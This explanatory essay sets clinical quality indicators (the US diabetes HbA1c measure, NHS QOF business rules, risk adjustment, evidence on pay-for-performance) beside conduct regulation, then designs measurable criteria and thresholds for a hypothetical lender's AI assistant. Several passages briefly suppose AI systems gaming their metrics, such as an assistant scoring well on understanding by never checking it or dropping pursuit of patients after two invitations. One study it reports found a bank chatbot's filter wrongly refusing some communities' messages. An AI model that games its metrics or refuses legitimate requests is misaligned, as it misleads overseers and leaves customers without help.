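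A widely used American indicator gives the percentage of patients with diabetes whose blood sugar is poorly controlled. It relies on a blood test called HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, or on a similar estimate from a glucose monitor. NCQA's *Diabetes*, the specification by the National Committee for Quality Assurance, has five parts:

1. **Measurement period.** The calendar year, from 1 January to 31 December.
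2. **Initial population.** Patients aged 18 to 75 at the end of the year who have diabetes and had at least one qualifying visit during the year.
3. **Denominator.** The patients the indicator could apply to, which here means the whole initial population.
4. **Exclusions.** Patients in hospice or palliative care, and patients aged 66 or over who live long term in a nursing home or who are frail and also have an advanced illness or take dementia medication.
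5. **Numerator.** Patients whose most recent result was above 9%, was missing from the record, or doesn't exist because nobody did the test.

The eCQI Resource Center's *Diabetes* (2025), a flow chart of the 2026 version, gives a worked example. A clinic has 100 patients in the denominator, excludes 20 and finds 40 in the numerator. Its rate is 40 divided by 80, or 50%. A lower rate is better because the numerator counts failures.

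Each part of the indicator involves a choice that could have been made differently. Requiring a visit protects the clinic from blame for people it never saw, but it also excludes patients who have lost touch with their doctors. Using the most recent result means that a patient who spent most of the year at 10% and finished it at 8.9% counts as controlled. Counting a missing test as a failure stops a clinic from improving its rate by not testing the patients it is worried about. An AI system's specification needs a similar rule, or an assistant could score well on customer understanding by never checking whether customers understand.

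The threshold of 9% is also well above what doctors aim for. The American Diabetes Association recommends a goal below 7% for many adults and a looser one, such as below 8%, for patients who have limited life expectancy or for whom treatment does more harm than good. The higher threshold makes it harder to argue that a patient had a good reason for exceeding it. But a clinic gets no credit for lowering a patient's reading from 8.8% to 6.8%, which could matter a great deal to the patient.

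### From a definition to code

American measure authors write these definitions in Clinical Quality Language, a standard from the health data organisation HL7 that both people and computers can read. MITRE's *Clinical Quality Language (CQL)* gives these expressions as simple examples:

```
AgeInYears() >= 18
exists [Condition: "Diabetes"]
```

Software translates such expressions into a machine-readable format and runs them against patient records. In the diabetes measure, a short chain of definitions collects every blood-sugar reading from the measurement period, finds the most recent day with a reading, takes the lowest reading from that day, and checks whether it is above 9%.

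"Diabetes" in the code refers to a value set, which is a list of the diagnosis codes that count as diabetes. Much of an indicator's meaning depends on these lists. The eCQI Resource Center's *Diabetes*, the page for the 2026 version, records that the "Advanced Illness" list gained 356 codes from SNOMED, an international vocabulary of clinical terms, and lost 160. The measure's one-sentence description stayed the same, but the set of patients a clinic could exclude may have changed.

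Measure developers test their code on invented patients. CMS's *Measure Authoring Development Integrated Environment (MADiE) User Guide* (2026), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, explains that this shows whether the logic "encodes their intent". The developer builds a patient record, states the result it should produce, and runs the measure. For example, a 50-year-old with diabetes, a visit and no blood test should count in the numerator. A 50-year-old with a result of exactly 9.0% should not, and a 70-year-old in a nursing home should be excluded from the measure. According to CMS's *Measure Authoring Development Integrated Environment (MADiE) FHIR Test Case User Guide* (2026), the software then compares expected and actual results and highlights the lines of code that passed in green and those that failed in red.

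A developer could do the same with a conduct specification by writing test conversations with expected answers before grading real ones. Such tests can reveal that a criterion doesn't work as its author intended, but not whether the intention was right, because the author also supplies the expected answers.

Even tested code leaves questions of interpretation. In ONC's *eCQM 122 Diabetes*, an entry on a federal issue tracker, officials explain that a patient-reported test can count as long as the results go to a laboratory or a provider's office for analysis. A clinic that read only the public description could easily have guessed otherwise.

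### England's rules and the order of the steps

The closest English indicator, DM020, covers patients with diabetes who do not have moderate or severe frailty. It gives the percentage whose latest HbA1c, taken in the past 12 months, was 58 mmol/mol or less, which is about 7.5% on the American scale. NHS England's *Diabetes mellitus QOF Business Rules* (2024) sets out the logic that computers applied to patient records in 2024/25. In slightly condensed form, it runs as follows:

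1. Take everyone on the practice's diabetes register, which covers ages 17 and over, and remove patients whose latest frailty diagnosis is moderate or severe.
2. Keep every patient who has met the blood-sugar target, whatever else the record contains.
3. Among the rest, remove patients who had an alternative blood test instead, who already take the most treatment they can tolerate, for whom a clinician has judged the care unsuitable, or who declined the test or the care.
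4. Remove patients who have had two invitations and no test result since.
5. Remove patients who joined the practice or received their diagnosis in the past nine months.
6. Keep everyone who remains.

The patients from steps 2 and 6 make up the denominator, and those from step 2 are the numerator. NHS England uses the word "exclusion" only for patients outside the indicator's definition, such as the frail patients in step 1. It calls the removals in steps 3 to 5 "personalised care adjustments".

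The order matters because the computer checks for success before it applies any adjustment. It counts a patient who declined care as a success if their blood sugar is good, but excludes them from the calculation if it is poor. The adjustments can therefore raise a practice's rate but never lower it.

Suppose a practice has 500 patients with diabetes and no serious frailty. Adjustments remove 40 of them, and 345 meet the target. The reported rate is 345 out of 460, or 75.0%. None of the 40 met the target, since otherwise step 2 would have kept them, so the share of all 500 patients at the target is 69.0%. The practice earns points according to where its rate falls between a lower threshold of 35% and an upper threshold of 75%:

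points = 17 × (rate − 35) ÷ (75 − 35)

At 75.0% it earns all 17 points. If the calculation had used all 500 patients, it would have earned about 14.5.

Both percentages are correct. The 75.0% measures how the practice did with the patients it could reasonably have been expected to bring to the target, which a supervisor would want to know to judge the practice fairly. The 69.0% is the percentage of patients whose blood sugar is controlled, which someone planning eye clinics would need. Anyone who reports results for an AI assistant should publish both kinds of figure, along with the number of cases removed and the reasons, partly because removing awkward cases is also a way of gaming an indicator.

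There are good reasons to remove some patients from an indicator. NHS England explains that a single blood-sugar target for everyone could lead doctors to over-treat older and frail people. Frail patients have their own indicator with a limit of 75 mmol/mol (about 9%), which NHS England chose as a level they should not exceed, to avoid symptoms. Doctors should still set individual targets below that limit. A specification for a financial assistant might similarly need a separate criterion for customers in arrears, instead of applying one criterion to everyone or having none for those customers.

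NHS England also warns against using the payment rules as instructions for care. The rules exclude a patient after two unanswered invitations, and some clinical software then stopped reminding the doctor that the patient needed a check. NHS England told suppliers to keep the reminder on screen. It gives a similar warning about the registers, which are used for payment and audit and may miss people who need follow-up. An AI system given the payment rules as its objective would have an incentive to stop pursuing patients after two unanswered invitations.

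### Adjusting for how ill the patients were

Exclusions are a crude way to make a comparison fair, because a patient either counts fully or not at all. For outcomes such as death, analysts usually keep the patients and adjust for their risk. They use past data to estimate each patient's chance of dying under average care, given factors such as age and diagnosis, and add up these chances to get the expected number of deaths. They then divide the actual number of deaths by the expected number, so a ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected.

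Suppose a hospital treats 800 low-risk patients, each with a 1% chance of dying, and 200 high-risk patients, each with a 10% chance. Its expected number of deaths is 8 plus 20, or 28. If 28 patients die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.0. A second hospital treats 200 low-risk and 800 high-risk patients, so its expected number is 82. If 74 die there, its death rate of 7.4% is much higher than the first hospital's 2.8%, but its ratio is 0.90, which is better.

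Adjustment can change the conclusion of a study as well as a league table. *Impact of pay-for-performance on mortality in diabetes patients in Taiwan* followed patients for an average of about five years. Patients whose doctors took part in a payment scheme had a death rate 24% lower than other patients. After the researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, the difference shrank to 11%, and the range of plausible values (from 26% lower to 7% higher) included no difference. Much of the apparent benefit may have come from differences between the patients in the scheme and those outside it.

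The ratio has several weaknesses. It adjusts only for what is in the record, so a hospital whose patients are sicker than others with the same diagnosis looks worse than it is. A hospital that records more diagnoses raises its expected deaths and improves its ratio without preventing any deaths. Adjusting for a complication that the hospital caused would excuse the hospital for it. The expected number of deaths is based on average care, so if care is poor everywhere, a hospital with a ratio of 1.0 is providing poor care.

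Small numbers also make these ratios unreliable. If a unit is expected to have 4 deaths in a year and has 6, its ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.5, but chance alone would produce 6 or more deaths about one year in five. A firm would face the same problem if it judged an AI assistant on a handful of serious losses among its customers. It would also need to adjust for risk before comparing an assistant for people in debt with one for people choosing savings accounts. The American blood-sugar measure has no risk adjustment, so it relies on exclusions to keep comparisons fair.

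### Whether patients got healthier

The QOF began across the UK in April 2004 with more than 150 indicators and initially supplied 20–25% of practices' income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of what happened when payments for indicators started and stopped. For the 11 studies with enough data to estimate trends, the review compared each indicator with the level it would have reached if its earlier trend had continued. For example, if a practice checked 70% of patients and the figure was rising by 2 percentage points a year, only an increase beyond 72% would count as an effect in the first year.

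The table gives the median difference from the earlier trend, in percentage points.

| Type of indicator | 1 year after payment began | 3 years after payment began | 1 year after payment ended | 3 years after payment ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple processes, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex processes, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
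| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatment and immunisation | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

Payment clearly affected recorded care in the first year, mostly processes. Intermediate outcomes, which are closer to health, changed least at first. By the third year, the typical indicator was about where its earlier trend would have put it, partly because care was already improving before 2004 and a practice near 100% has little room to improve further.

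The evidence on withdrawing payments comes mainly from 2014, when many indicators left the scheme, and from 2016, when Scotland ended all QOF payments. One study compared Scotland with England, where payments continued. The losses look larger than the gains partly because researchers studied different indicators for each. For the sets of indicators with data on both, the median gain three years after payment began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after it ended was 3.9.

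Some of these changes were in what practices recorded rather than in patients' health. The QOF counts an unrecorded blood pressure as uncontrolled. Suppose a practice with 100 patients measures 90 of them and finds 70 at the target, giving a rate of 70%. If it measures only 75 after payment stops, and the same proportion of those measured are at the target, the rate falls to 58% even though nobody's blood pressure has changed. Ho and colleagues think that changes in recording, and in some cases gaming, probably explain part of both the gains and the losses. They recommend that schemes like this use independent measurements instead of the data that providers submit for payment.

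There is little evidence on whether the QOF improved health. The review cites one study that compared the UK with a matched set of other countries and found that deaths related to the QOF's conditions fell no faster than expected. Another study looked at emergency hospital admissions that good primary care can often prevent. Compared with unrelated admissions, those for QOF conditions fell by 2.7% in the first year and 7.7% by the third, but other programmes were also aimed at reducing the same admissions at the time.

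Nobody has shown that the QOF reduced deaths, even though it had clinical evidence for its indicators, large sums to spend and computerised records. It may still have saved lives, since national death rates have many causes and respond slowly. A developer whose assistant improves on a well-chosen process criterion should therefore be cautious about assuming that customers are better off.

Ho and colleagues also found signs that care outside the paid indicators suffered. Nineteen indicators that never carried a payment were a median of 1.9 points below their earlier trend after three years, and patients in another study reported slightly worse continuity of care. Practices may have shifted attention from unpaid work to paid work. If the reward covers only some of what customers need, training could similarly lead an assistant to neglect the rest.

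### Retirement and yearly revision

Health services retire indicators when the evidence changes, a better definition replaces the old one, or almost every provider scores so well that the indicator no longer distinguishes between them. In the withdrawal studies, recorded care was stable before payments stopped and then fell, which shows the risk of retiring an indicator because everyone passes it. A developer who drops a criterion from training because every recent version of a model meets it should keep testing whether new versions do.

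In 2026/27, NHS England replaced ten indicators with new ones. Two new indicators for blood pressure in heart disease and stroke replaced the separate ones for each condition, and they now leave out people with moderate or severe frailty. Other additions cover obesity treatment, a four-drug combination for heart failure, and a set of eight yearly checks for diabetes. When NHS England substantially changes an indicator's wording or logic, it gives the indicator a new number and never reuses the old one, so that readers don't mistake a change of definition for a change in care. The current business rules are version 51, last updated in July 2026.

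The American programme also revises its measures every year. CMS announced the 2027 specifications in May 2026, in a notice that appears in the Kansas Hospital Association's *Updated eCQM Specifications and Implementation Resources for 2027 Reporting/Performance Period* (2026). Providers cannot report on a measure for 2027 until CMS has put it through public comment and a final rule. CMS is moving its measures to FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health data, but the cqframework's *dQM CMS Content Implementation Guide* describes the FHIR versions as works in progress.

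A measure can be in official use without outside endorsement. The specification for the blood-sugar measure lists no endorsement, and the measure's owner, NCQA, states that it is not a clinical guideline and does not set a standard of medical care.

### What conduct regulation lacks

Clinical indicators depend on agreed evidence. Researchers had linked high blood pressure to strokes, and treatment to fewer strokes, long before anyone wrote a blood-pressure indicator. Conduct regulation has much less evidence to draw on. A bank can find out whether customers remember a charge after reading about it, but no comparable body of research links one way of explaining a pension to better retirements. This is probably the most serious gap, because without such evidence a precise criterion may measure something that makes no difference to customers.

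Clinical quality indicators depend on coded records. English practices use the same SNOMED codes, so one set of rules runs on all of them, and a practice that invents its own codes gets no credit for the work it records with them. Financial firms keep good records of money and dates, but they share no code for "the customer understood the risk" or "the customer needs this money within a year". A language model could extract such facts from a conversation, but someone would first have to define them and check that the model extracts them correctly.

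Health services also have permanent expert bodies. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends indicators for the QOF, and technical experts review the American code lists each year. The FCA consults on its rules and publishes long guidance, but it mostly lets firms choose their own measures. The FSA did the same under Treating Customers Fairly, with little success.

Conduct regulation comes closest to clinical quality indicators in that it is also revised. The FCA amends the Consumer Duty, but the Duty is text for people to interpret. The FCA doesn't issue numbered versions of a test, with a list of changes and sample cases to run.

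A developer could start with the parts of a conduct standard that already have good records, such as prices, rejected claims and cancellation times. It would then define a population, exclusions and a measurement period for each. For customer understanding, the developer would have to produce some of the missing evidence itself, for example by checking whether customers who correctly answer a question about charges later incur fewer avoidable fees.

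## Turning a good outcome into measurable criteria and thresholds

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026) reports on how well firms were choosing and using their own indicators under the Consumer Duty. It draws on board reports, firms' answers to information requests, and a survey of 56 firms.

Some firms had a broad statement about good outcomes and a list of performance figures, but did not clearly explain what a good outcome looked like at each stage or how the figures measured it. Some used measures of their own activity as proxies for good outcomes, such as conversion rates (the share of people who go on to buy) or the completion of reviews. Many set precise thresholds without clearly explaining why those values separated good outcomes from poor ones. One firm had thresholds for complaints, file reviews, client retention and mortgage reviews, but could not consistently explain their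 basis.

The FCA wrote of "some" and "many" firms without counting them, so the review doesn't show how common each fault is, or whether firms are doing better than in March 2008, when 13% could measure fairness. The faults are much the same as in 2008. The FCA intends to use the findings in its supervision, so firms can expect questions about them.

The better firms had taken most of the following steps, though the FCA describes them in separate examples and not as one procedure:

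1. Map the customer's journey.
2. List the foreseeable harms at each stage.
3. Define a good and a poor outcome for each stage.
4. Choose indicators.
5. Test the construct validity of each indicator.
6. Set thresholds.
7. Split the results by customer group.
8. Record the reasons.

The running example is a hypothetical AI assistant for a lender's customers who have missed payments. It works inside the lender's app and can see the loan account. It asks about income and spending, offers repayment arrangements within the lender's limits, and can hand the conversation to trained staff.

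### The journey, its harms and the outcomes

One firm in the FCA's review defined good outcomes separately for each key product and described what customers should experience when they joined, used the service and left. Other firms started from the ways a product could harm people and wrote outcomes to address those harms. The lender can combine both approaches in one table.

| Stage | Foreseeable harm | Good outcome | Poor outcome |
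|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | A frightened customer stops replying while charges build up | The customer learns what they owe and what happens next | Silence until the lender ends the loan agreement |
| Explaining the problem | A customer mentions having no money for food, and the assistant moves on to its next question | Trained staff take over quickly | Nobody notices, or the customer has to tell the story three times |
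| Working out a payment | The assistant overlooks rent or childcare | The payment leaves enough for essentials | The customer goes without, or borrows elsewhere to pay |
| Agreeing an arrangement | The customer doesn't know how it affects their credit record | The customer can state the amount, the date and the consequences | The customer finds out when another lender refuses them |
| Keeping to it | Income falls again and the customer is too embarrassed to say so | The customer changes the arrangement before missing a payment | The arrangement collapses and charges restart |

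The good outcomes don't include "the customer agrees to pay", because people under pressure agree to payments they can't afford. A customer who refuses an arrangement and goes to a free debt adviser may have had a good outcome, even though the lender didn't secure a payment.

This work can be simple. Some smaller firms in the review described good outcomes in plain language for a few stages of their main product, then checked them with figures they already had, such as complaints and missed service standards. The FCA thought this proportionate.

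### What a faster reply shows

An accurate indicator can still leave out most of the outcome. One firm in the review learned that customers wanted a more direct way to raise queries than the formal complaints process. It added a chat to its app, then used AI to route customers to the right team and to look for keywords that might indicate vulnerability, so that staff could prioritize those cases. Over six months, the average time to a first response fell from 22 hours to under 2 minutes, and the average time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. The FCA presents this as good practice.

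Response time is evidence about access to support. A customer who waits 22 hours for a reply may give up, and a day's delay can mean another charge for someone behind on a loan. But a first response can be an automatic greeting, and a firm might count a query as resolved when the customer stops typing.

Averages also hide the worst cases. If 990 of 1,000 customers get an instant greeting and the other ten wait three hours, the average wait is 1.8 minutes. The average resolution time could even have fallen without any improvement for customers with difficult problems. Suppose a firm receives 100 difficult queries a month and takes four days to resolve each one. If its new chat then attracts 3,900 simple questions a month that take half an hour each, the average falls to 2.9 hours, although the difficult queries still take four days. Nothing in the FCA's account suggests that this happened,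 but the two averages don't rule it out. They also don't show whether the answers were right, or how many vulnerable customers used words that weren't on the keyword list.

Another firm found unclear live chats, verification delays and repeat contact, and agreed remedies, but later evidence showed that its staff were still passing customers from one agent to another. The FCA found the evidence stronger where firms had tested whether repeat contact, avoidable effort and unresolved cases had fallen. The lender could therefore report how long its slowest 5% of responses took, alongside the average, and the share of customers who come back about the same problem within two weeks.

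The FCA also criticised firms that relied on lagging indicators, which change only after the harm has happened. For the lender, complaints and defaults are lagging indicators. A rise in the number of customers who abandon the chat when the assistant asks about their income would show up much sooner, but it is weaker evidence of harm, so the lender needs both kinds of indicator.

### Testing construct validity

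The share of customers who agree to a repayment arrangement can be a misleading indicator, although it is quick and cheap to collect and the lender already records it. It is a conversion rate, so it counts agreements whether or not customers keep paying. Suppose one version of the assistant gets 80 of every 100 customers to agree, and 40 of them are still paying six months later. Another version gets 60 to agree, and 48 are still paying. The agreement rate would rank the first version higher, even though fewer of its customers are still paying.

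The lender can look for this kind of failure before it relies on an indicator. It can compare the indicator with a slower but better measurement on a small sample, for example by having debt specialists interview 100 customers about their arrangements and checking whether a short quiz produces the same results. It can also test a version of the assistant that has been altered never to mention credit records. If that version scores as well as the normal one, the indicator isn't measuring whether customers understand how an arrangement affects their credit record. Scores that rise whenever the assistant is more polite are suspicious too. Months later, the lender can check whether customers who did well on the indicator kept up their payments and their other bills.

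Consistency is a separate property from accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different set-ups. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups produced the same label, but it differed from the human coders' label. The human labels are also open to question. For example, the coders filed a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three set-ups labelled it social welfare, which is also a fair reading.

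Yorke then kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed. The main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. A lender that drops the conversations its reviewers disagree about would probably inflate its measured accuracy in the same way, since reviewers are likely to disagree most about hard cases, such as a customer who hints at a gambling problem. Newer models may label more accurately, but leaving out the hard cases would inflate their scores too.

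### Setting thresholds

Many properties of AI systems have no agreed threshold. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARLA* that bias, robustness, accuracy and explainability all have plenty of metrics, but there is no consensus on what score counts as compliance in a given context. Much therefore depends on expert judgement.

Firms in the FCA's review based their thresholds on past performance, outside benchmarks and the judgement of senior managers. One firm used its own history but reviewed the targets at least once a year, questioned whether they were too easy, and sometimes set them above its past results. History is a sensible place to start, but if the lender's staff have always missed one customer crisis in five, a threshold based on their record would allow the assistant to miss the same proportion.

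Converting a threshold into a number of people makes it easier to judge. If 200 customers a month tell the assistant about a crisis, a 95% threshold for handing them to staff allows it to miss ten. Managers can then discuss whether missing ten is tolerable and what else might identify those customers, such as a daily check of transcripts.

A threshold can also trigger a review without deciding its result. One firm that sold high-risk products flagged customers whose net deposits were high compared with their declared income, then reviewed each one. It closed the accounts of customers who were borrowing to trade, and checked on the welfare of some who deposited frequently. Other requirements, such as the insurance renewal rule, suit a fixed limit in the software. For the lender, one such limit is that no payment may exceed the customer's spare income.

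Thresholds also depend on the measuring procedure. Yorke applied the same rule to all eight set-ups, flagging a label for human review if the model's extracted confidence score was below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of labels under one set-up and 41.0% under another, possibly in part because the procedure sometimes extracted the score before the model had reached its final answer. A lender that uses such a score to choose which chats its staff will read should recheck the rule whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

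The table gives six criteria for the assistant. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real lender would need its own evidence for each.

| Criterion | Indicator | Threshold | Data source | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant never threatens customers, misstates consequences or ignores an emergency | Serious failures in test conversations | None in 300 before each release | Debt specialists' review of the conversations | Rare failures can escape 300 tests |
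| Customers in crisis reach a person | Share of those who disclose a crisis and reach trained staff within 15 minutes, in opening hours | 95%, with a review of every miss | Transcripts and call-system times | Leaves out customers who only hint |
| Payments are affordable | Share of arrangements with a payment no higher than income minus essential spending | 100%, as a fixed limit in the software | Customers' own figures and bank transactions | Customers forget expenses, and software misreads transactions |
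| Customers understand the arrangement | Share who can give the amount, date and consequences two days later | 90% overall and in each group | Short quiz of a random sample | Confused customers are less likely to reply |
| Arrangements last | Share still on track after six months | At least the rate for staff-made arrangements with similar customers | Loan records | Slow, and some customers keep paying by going without essentials |
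| Customers don't leave without help | Share who leave with no arrangement, hand-over or referral and are still in arrears 30 days later | Investigate above 10%, or if one group is 3 points worse than another | Chat logs linked to loan records | Some customers find help elsewhere |

The weakness in the affordability data has affected at least one firm in the FCA's review, which found that its software was putting tax payments in the wrong category and did not always recognise gambling. Refining the rules improved accuracy by 12.8%. An assistant that overlooked a regular tax payment would overestimate what a self-employed customer could afford, and the arrangement would still pass the 100% threshold.

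### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the debt specialists read 300 test conversations and find no serious failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the assistant fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, and this falls to about 5% when *p* is 1%:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

If 300 test conversations contain no serious failures, the lender can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free conversations, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. One serious failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

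A serious failure rate of 1% would mean 200 serious failures a month for an assistant that holds 20,000 conversations in that time. The lender may decide that 300 tests are enough for a limited trial with staff watching, and that a full release needs 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, that they resemble real ones, and that reviewers notice every failure. Thirty scenarios repeated ten times each provide less information than 300 different ones. If reviewers catch only 80% of serious failures, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. If every test customer writes clearly and calmly, the result applies only to customers who write that way.

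Chance also matters for ordinary thresholds. Yorke cites an official British framework for testing AI that gives an example in which reviewers must accept more than 80% of sampled outputs. If they accept 85 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 77% to 91%, so it may well be below the threshold. If they accept 340 of 400, also 85%, the interval narrows to about 81% to 88%. The lender should decide in advance whether a threshold applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval, which is safer for serious harms. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that standards could require a confidence interval with every safety-relevant metric and a report of how much results vary between runs.

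### Comparing groups of customers

Some firms in the FCA's review tracked vulnerable customers as a single group, without separating those with health problems from those with little money or a recent bereavement. One firm said the group was too small to divide. Small numbers are a real obstacle, because detecting a modest difference between groups takes far more data than most people expect.

Suppose 10% of customers in good health leave the assistant without help, and the lender wants to be able to tell if the rate among customers with health problems is 13%. The usual requirements are a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups don't differ, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. The number of conversations needed in each group is

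n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. With only 300 conversations per group, the lender would detect the difference about one time in five. A report of "no significant difference" from a test that small is nearly worthless as evidence of equal treatment. Larger gaps are much easier to find, and telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 conversations per group.

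If a group is too small, the lender can combine several months of data or have someone read every case. It can also simulate pairs of conversations in which both customers have the same debt and income but only one mentions an illness. Pairing removes much of the random variation. If only the illness version fails in 5% of pairs and only the other version fails in 2%, about 610 pairs are enough to detect the same three-point gap. However, the pairs test only how the assistant reacts to the mention of illness, and a customer who is actually ill may also be tired, write less clearly and give up sooner.

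Splitting the data many ways makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, even if the assistant treats everyone alike. The lender should choose its main comparisons beforehand and treat any other difference as a reason to collect more data.

Buscemi and colleagues tested Berry, the customer chatbot of Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, for bias. They began with seven categories, such as country of origin, and ended with eleven after a workshop with the bank's customer service team. The team drafted more than a hundred test challenges in English, French and German, which the researchers turned into thousands of test runs. The researchers found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter refused some messages from certain communities as inappropriate while accepting messages with much the same meaning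 from others. A test that only counted discriminatory replies would have missed this, and the researchers had not designed theirs to look for it.

The study covers one bank and doesn't report how often the filter misfired. Still, the lender has good reason to add refusals to its indicators, because a filter that blocks any mention of gambling or self-harm would turn away the customers who most need to reach a person.

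### Recording the reasons

The stronger firms in the FCA's review could explain why each threshold helped to identify harm. For the quiz on repayment arrangements, the lender's record might read:

> The threshold is 90%. Trained staff achieved 88% with 500 customers in March. A customer who misunderstands the date is likely to miss the first payment. In interviews with 100 customers, debt specialists agreed with the quiz result in 91 cases. Only 35% of customers answered the quiz, so the true figure may be lower. Testing did not include customers who use a translator. The head of customer support approved this on 2 April. The next review is in October, or when the model changes.

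The lender should write the entry before seeing the assistant's results, because afterwards it could easily find a reason for whatever threshold the assistant passes.

Bisconti and Galisai recommend collecting such reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence and states the remaining risk. The provider updates it after retraining and decides in advance which changes require a new evaluation. Buscemi and colleagues say that if many organisations document how they chose their thresholds, the people who write later standards can also use those records.

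### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves a similar gap. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define "appropriate". Its high-risk list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but an assistant that only helps existing borrowers with arrears would probably fall outside it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy in the Act means how well a system does the job it was designed for, not the statistic of the same name. Providers must list their metrics, justify them, and report the accuracy expected for relevant groups.

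The Act leaves providers to choose the metrics, how to balance and measure them, and the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that each choice involves a judgement about which errors are worse. They give the example of a melanoma detection app, which could be right more than 99% of the time without ever detecting the disease, because melanoma is so rare.

The lender has the same problem with customers in crisis. Suppose 20 of 1,000 customers are in crisis, and the assistant hands 50 people to staff, including 18 of the 20. Its recall (the share of crises it found) is 90%, but its precision (the share of hand-overs that were needed) is only 36%. It has made 34 mistakes, 2 missed crises and 32 unnecessary hand-overs, so its statistical accuracy is 96.6%. An assistant that never handed anyone over would score 98.0%. Almost anyone would prefer the first assistant, but to justify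 that choice the lender has to say that missing a person in crisis is much worse than an unnecessary hand-over, and ideally how much worse.

Combining recall and precision into one score makes it harder for an outsider to see how the provider weighed them. Reporting them separately is clearer, but each then needs its own threshold. Comparing the system with a human still requires someone to choose between the average human and the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an AI system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, whereas one that supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to. By the same reasoning, an assistant that people use instead of calling trained staff needs a higher threshold than one that covers the hours when no staff are working.

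The EU relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies, to fill in such details. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Progress on accuracy has been slow. Early in 2026 the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in one part of a series on trustworthy AI. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed drafts in that series on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy. A separate accuracy standard began as a new project on 4 August, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN. In October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited an AI Act standard for the first time, on quality management, according to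 Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even a finished accuracy standard is unlikely to contain the number a lender needs. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect standards to concentrate on procedure, because standards bodies tend to avoid hard questions of value and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates. Bisconti and Galisai add that, as an engineering matter, a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the tests and that profiles for each sector add the thresholds. This division seems right, but someone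 has to write the profiles, and the Luxembourg sheet lists none for consumer lending among the main drafts.

The Consumer Duty gives the lender somewhat more guidance because it describes results for customers, such as informed decisions, while "accuracy" describes the system. But neither provides a threshold.

### Who should set the thresholds

The lender knows its products and customers, and it holds the transcripts. Yorke accepts that such knowledge can be a reason to leave the choice to the organisation, provided it has to justify what it chose. But the lender profits from collecting debts, and its customers bear most of the harm from a threshold that is too low. The FCA's review also suggests that many firms pick numbers they can't explain when left to choose.

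A supervisor has a public mandate and can compare firms. The FCA could find out how often AI assistants at fifty lenders miss a customer in crisis, which no single lender can do. But the FCA lacks the kind of evidence that supports NHS England's thresholds, and if it set a threshold for crisis hand-overs today, lenders would probably aim just above it.

Standards bodies are good at defining how to measure something so that two laboratories get the same result, but they have a weaker claim to decide how many missed crises are acceptable. Their work is also hard for outsiders to follow. An NGO complained about this, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Ombudsman noted the Commission's explanation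 that the AI committee shares its minutes and participant list among participants. Any interested party in a member country can comment on a draft during a public stage, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains, but few people who are behind on a loan have the time or technical knowledge to do so.

Yet those people know how much harm the failures do. Someone who has been in arrears can say whether it is worse to repeat a painful story to a second person or to have the assistant ignore it, and the lender needs that judgement to balance recall against precision. A panel of twenty customers can't estimate an error rate, and people willing to join a panel may differ from those who avoid the lender. Debt advice charities see many more cases and could speak for some of the people who stay away.

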